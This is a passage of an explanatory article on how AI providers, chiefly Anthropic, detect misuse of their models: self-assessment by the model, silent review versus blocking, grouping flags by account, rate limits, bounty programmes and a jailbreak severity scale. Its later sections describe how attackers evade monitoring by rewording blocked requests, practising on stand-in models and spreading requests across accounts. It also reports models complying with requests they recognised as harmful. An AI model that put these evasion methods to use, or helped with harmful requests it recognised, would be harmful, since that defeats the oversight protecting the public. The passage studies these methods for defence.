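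According to 凤凰网, Claude was trained first to imitate assessments written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and then through reinforcement learning. When the researchers left out every training example of cyberattacks, or of fraud, Claude detected the missing category almost as well. Detection also rose with model size, from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest. Both results suggest that Claude draws on its general understanding of harm rather than a fixed list of forbidden topics.

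Models can comply with a request and still recognise it as harmful, so asking a model about the conversation afterwards can catch misuse that it didn't refuse. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that Claude 3.7 responded to up to 30% of the requests that it correctly identified as harmful, and Mistral Large to more than half. However, *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (O'Shei, 2026) argues that a prompt that has persuaded Claude to help may also affect its judgment of the conversation, whereas a separate classifier is at least isolated from that persuasion.

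An attacker would also struggle to train a prompt policy to fool the review, because the attacker is never told the result. An account suspension gives some information, but it arrives late and doesn't show which of thousands of prompts caused it.

### Why the same check works badly as a block

Anthropic does not use self-assessment to block replies. 凤凰网 reports that in a test of blocking, the attackers' success rate fell from 79% to 54%. It says the rate did not fall further because attackers noticed each block and reworded their requests.

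Retries alone could produce a success rate like the reported 54%. Suppose the check stops 78% of jailbreaks that would otherwise succeed. With one try each, the success rate would fall from 79% to about 17%. If an attacker can reword a blocked request, and each version has the same 22% chance of passing the check, the attacker would get through 63% of the time within four tries and 71% within five. The overall success rate would then be 50% with four tries and 56% with five, which puts the reported 54% between the two.

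This makes the explanation plausible but does not prove it. 凤凰网 does not report how many tries the attackers had, and self-assessment may detect skilled jailbreaks less often than ordinary misuse. A test that blocked the same attacks but allowed no retries would separate the two causes.

If a provider reviews a request silently instead of blocking it, the attacker keeps the harmful answer. A provider can tolerate this more easily for a fraudulent message, which does most of its damage when criminals send it to thousands of people, than for instructions to make a weapon. So it makes sense to block requests on the most serious subjects and use silent review for a wider range of misuse.

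Silent review also differs from the hidden safeguard that Anthropic withdrew from Fable 5, because a review leaves the answer unchanged. According to Leodex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*, the safeguard made answers worse without warning, so customers it wrongly flagged could have relied on poor work.

### Ten million conversations

Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations a day and 10,000 of them (0.1%) are harmful. A detector with the rates reported for Fable 5 flags 7,800 of these. It also flags 1% of the 9,990,000 harmless conversations, which is 99,900. Of the 107,700 flags, about 7% are correct. If a reviewer needed two minutes for each flagged conversation, reading them all would take about 450 people working eight hours a day.

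Grouping the flags by account makes harmful use easier to identify. Suppose the conversations come from 100,000 accounts with 100 each, and 200 of these accounts produce all the harmful conversations, 50 apiece. Each harmful account then gets about 39 correct flags a day, while an ordinary account gets an average of one false flag. If the provider reviews every account with at least ten flags, it will find practically all 200 harmful accounts. If false flags fall at random, an ordinary account has less than a one in ten million chance of reaching ten, so the provider should review almost no ordinary accounts.

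In reality, false flags aren't randomly distributed across accounts. A security company or a toxicology laboratory might get one in every five conversations. If 100 of the accounts were like that, nearly all of them would also reach ten flags. The list would then contain about 300 accounts, two-thirds of them harmful. That share is still far higher than 7%, and the provider would have about 300 accounts to review instead of 107,700 conversations.

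Anthropic's software similarly groups the flags by organisation each night, according to 凤凰网, and accounts with several high-risk flags in one day go to the safety team. This process uncovered more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single API customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, it also exposed a group that was using Claude to write scripts for romance scams.

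Some misuse is visible only across many conversations. A click farm, which produces fake online activity for money, may send thousands of requests that each look ordinary. To find such patterns, Anthropic has a model summarise individual exchanges and then summarise the summaries, so that the monitoring system can compare many exchanges.

Training a prompt policy would also leave a pattern of many groups of similar requests for the same forbidden goals. UK AISI recommends monitoring across many requests for this reason. Its attack needed about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers and 800,000 against OpenAI's. The test accounts were exempt from bans, and UK AISI says repeated flags would probably have led to a ban on a standard account. The attack showed that the classifiers could fail, but an outsider would also have had to evade account bans.

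### Limits on tries and on accounts

Rate limits do little on their own to stop a training run, but they are more useful when the provider reviews accounts often. At 50 requests a minute, the 32,000 calls that Asawa and colleagues estimated for a frontier target would take less than 11 hours, so an attacker could start in the morning and finish before a nightly review. At five requests a minute, the same run would take about four and a half days, giving the provider at least four nightly reviews in which to detect it.

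A provider can also respond before it is sure enough to suspend anyone. Anthropic may apply more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly break its rules, and lift those filters after a period with few or no violations. If this happened to an account being used to train a prompt policy, some of what the policy had learned might stop working under the stricter filters.

Suspending an account stops the rewards, but the attacker keeps whatever the small model has already learned and loses very little if they can quickly open another account. Identity checks make this harder because each new account requires another verified person or business. They offer less protection against stolen credentials. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions cases in which attackers misused the credentials of legitimate companies, which are hard to detect unless the provider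 can recognise unusual behaviour on the account.

Providers can also use identity to give trusted people more access, as Anthropic does with its Mythos models. A trusted tier lets defenders do sensitive work while the provider keeps strict filters for everyone else. It also creates a more valuable target for thieves, and Forrester warns that it widens the gap between organisations that can get and afford such access and those that can't.

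Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) offers some indirect evidence of how well these measures work. It describes notable operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The groups behind them included suspected state-sponsored hackers and commercial spyware companies. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, all the operations used Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, which are less capable than Fable and Mythos. Stronger safeguards may have discouraged misuse of the newer models. But Fable 5 was on sale for less than three months of that period, and the cases include only misuse that Anthropic noticed.

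### Bounties and repairs

A provider can also pay outsiders to report jailbreaks, so that it learns of weaknesses early and can fix them before attackers make much use of them. Anthropic opened a reporting programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a website that connects companies with security researchers.

Governments also help providers test their safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that testers from the American and British institutes found flaws in the company's classifiers both before and after release. Anthropic fixed some individually, but after one universal jailbreak it redesigned the safeguards to address the whole class of attack. The testers could see the classifiers' scores and try versions with some or all of the protections removed, so they could find flaws faster than an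 outsider would.

Fast repair works best against a fixed prompt, which may stop working once the provider recognises it. A trained prompt policy can write other prompts, and if some of them still work after the repair, its owner can train it further by rewarding it for those. UK AISI similarly says that its own attack is a general method that a provider can't stop with one patch. Both companies have nevertheless added protections against it.

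Providers also need to decide which reports are urgent. Anthropic has drafted a scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. The rating combines scores for four properties:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
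- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The total sets a minimum level, which Anthropic can raise but not lower. A jailbreak with no capability gain is always CJS-0. Anthropic gives the example of a hypothetical jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. At that time, no other tool could have found the flaw, so the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every security scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0.

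A trained prompt policy is hard to rate on this scale. Each of its prompts may work on only one task, which suggests a low score for breadth, but the policy as a whole may work on many. Its owner can keep it private, which lowers discoverability, but anyone who obtained a copy could use it with little skill. Rating the policy as a single technique would reflect the danger better than rating each prompt separately.

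A scale might also settle some public disputes. In June 2026, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got useful information from Fable 5 on subjects including cybersecurity and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems, since a real one would have to get past the core safeguards and provide meaningful help. The capability score is meant to measure how much an answer helps an attacker.

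### How attackers can stay out of sight

Monitoring can't detect an attacker's practice on a stand-in model, but attacks often transfer poorly to leading closed models, so the attacker will probably still need many tries on the real target. If 5% of the trained prompt writer's prompts worked, the first success would take 20 tries on average, and a detector that flags 78% of harmful conversations would flag about 16 of those tries.

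That is enough to stand out in the example with a threshold of ten flags. But a full training run of 32,000 calls would produce about 25,000 flags, so practising elsewhere removes nearly all of the evidence. An attacker who needs only one answer might also get it before anyone reviews the account. Monitoring is therefore much better at stopping someone who wants ongoing help, such as a criminal group running a scam, than someone with a single question.

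Attackers can also divide their requests among accounts. In the example, an account that sent five harmful requests a day would almost never reach ten flags. But at that rate, a training run of 32,000 calls would take 100 accounts 64 days. The provider can try to link the accounts, for instance by similar text or a shared payment method. This requires stored data, which is the reason Anthropic gives for keeping conversations with its most capable models for 30 days. It says that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts, so checking each conversation and deleting it immediately would miss the pattern.

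### Privacy and honest research

Stored conversations are a risk to the customers who wrote them, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. Hospitals, banks and law firms hold information that the law may forbid them to share. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected the 30-day rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. In August 2026, OpenAI instead previewed a safety system for eligible business and API customers that doesn't require it to retain their data.

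The filters also block part of security researchers' ordinary work. Academics who measure refusals have a similar problem, because their tests can look like attacks. Self-assessment allows exceptions for such work. According to 凤凰网, an administrator can add a note to the hidden instruction saying that a customer is studying a particular open-source system. Claude then accepts work on that system but still flags attacks on other systems. A large company can probably arrange this more easily than a student or an independent researcher.

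Anthropic developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers, for companies that can't let it keep their data. A customer can store its conversations in its own cloud account, under encryption keys it controls. Anthropic's software analyses recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons or the use of stolen credentials. If the customer chooses fully automated review, no Anthropic employee reads the conversations, and the flags go to the customer's own staff. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the system entered public beta in November.

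This arrangement should work well against a rogue employee or a thief with a stolen password, since the customer wants to stop both. It would work badly if the customer itself were training a prompt policy to break refusals, because the warning would go to the people responsible. Anthropic offers the system only to eligible customers, which reduces that risk. Under its existing agreements with customers whose conversations it does not store, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its rules, which gives it another source of evidence.
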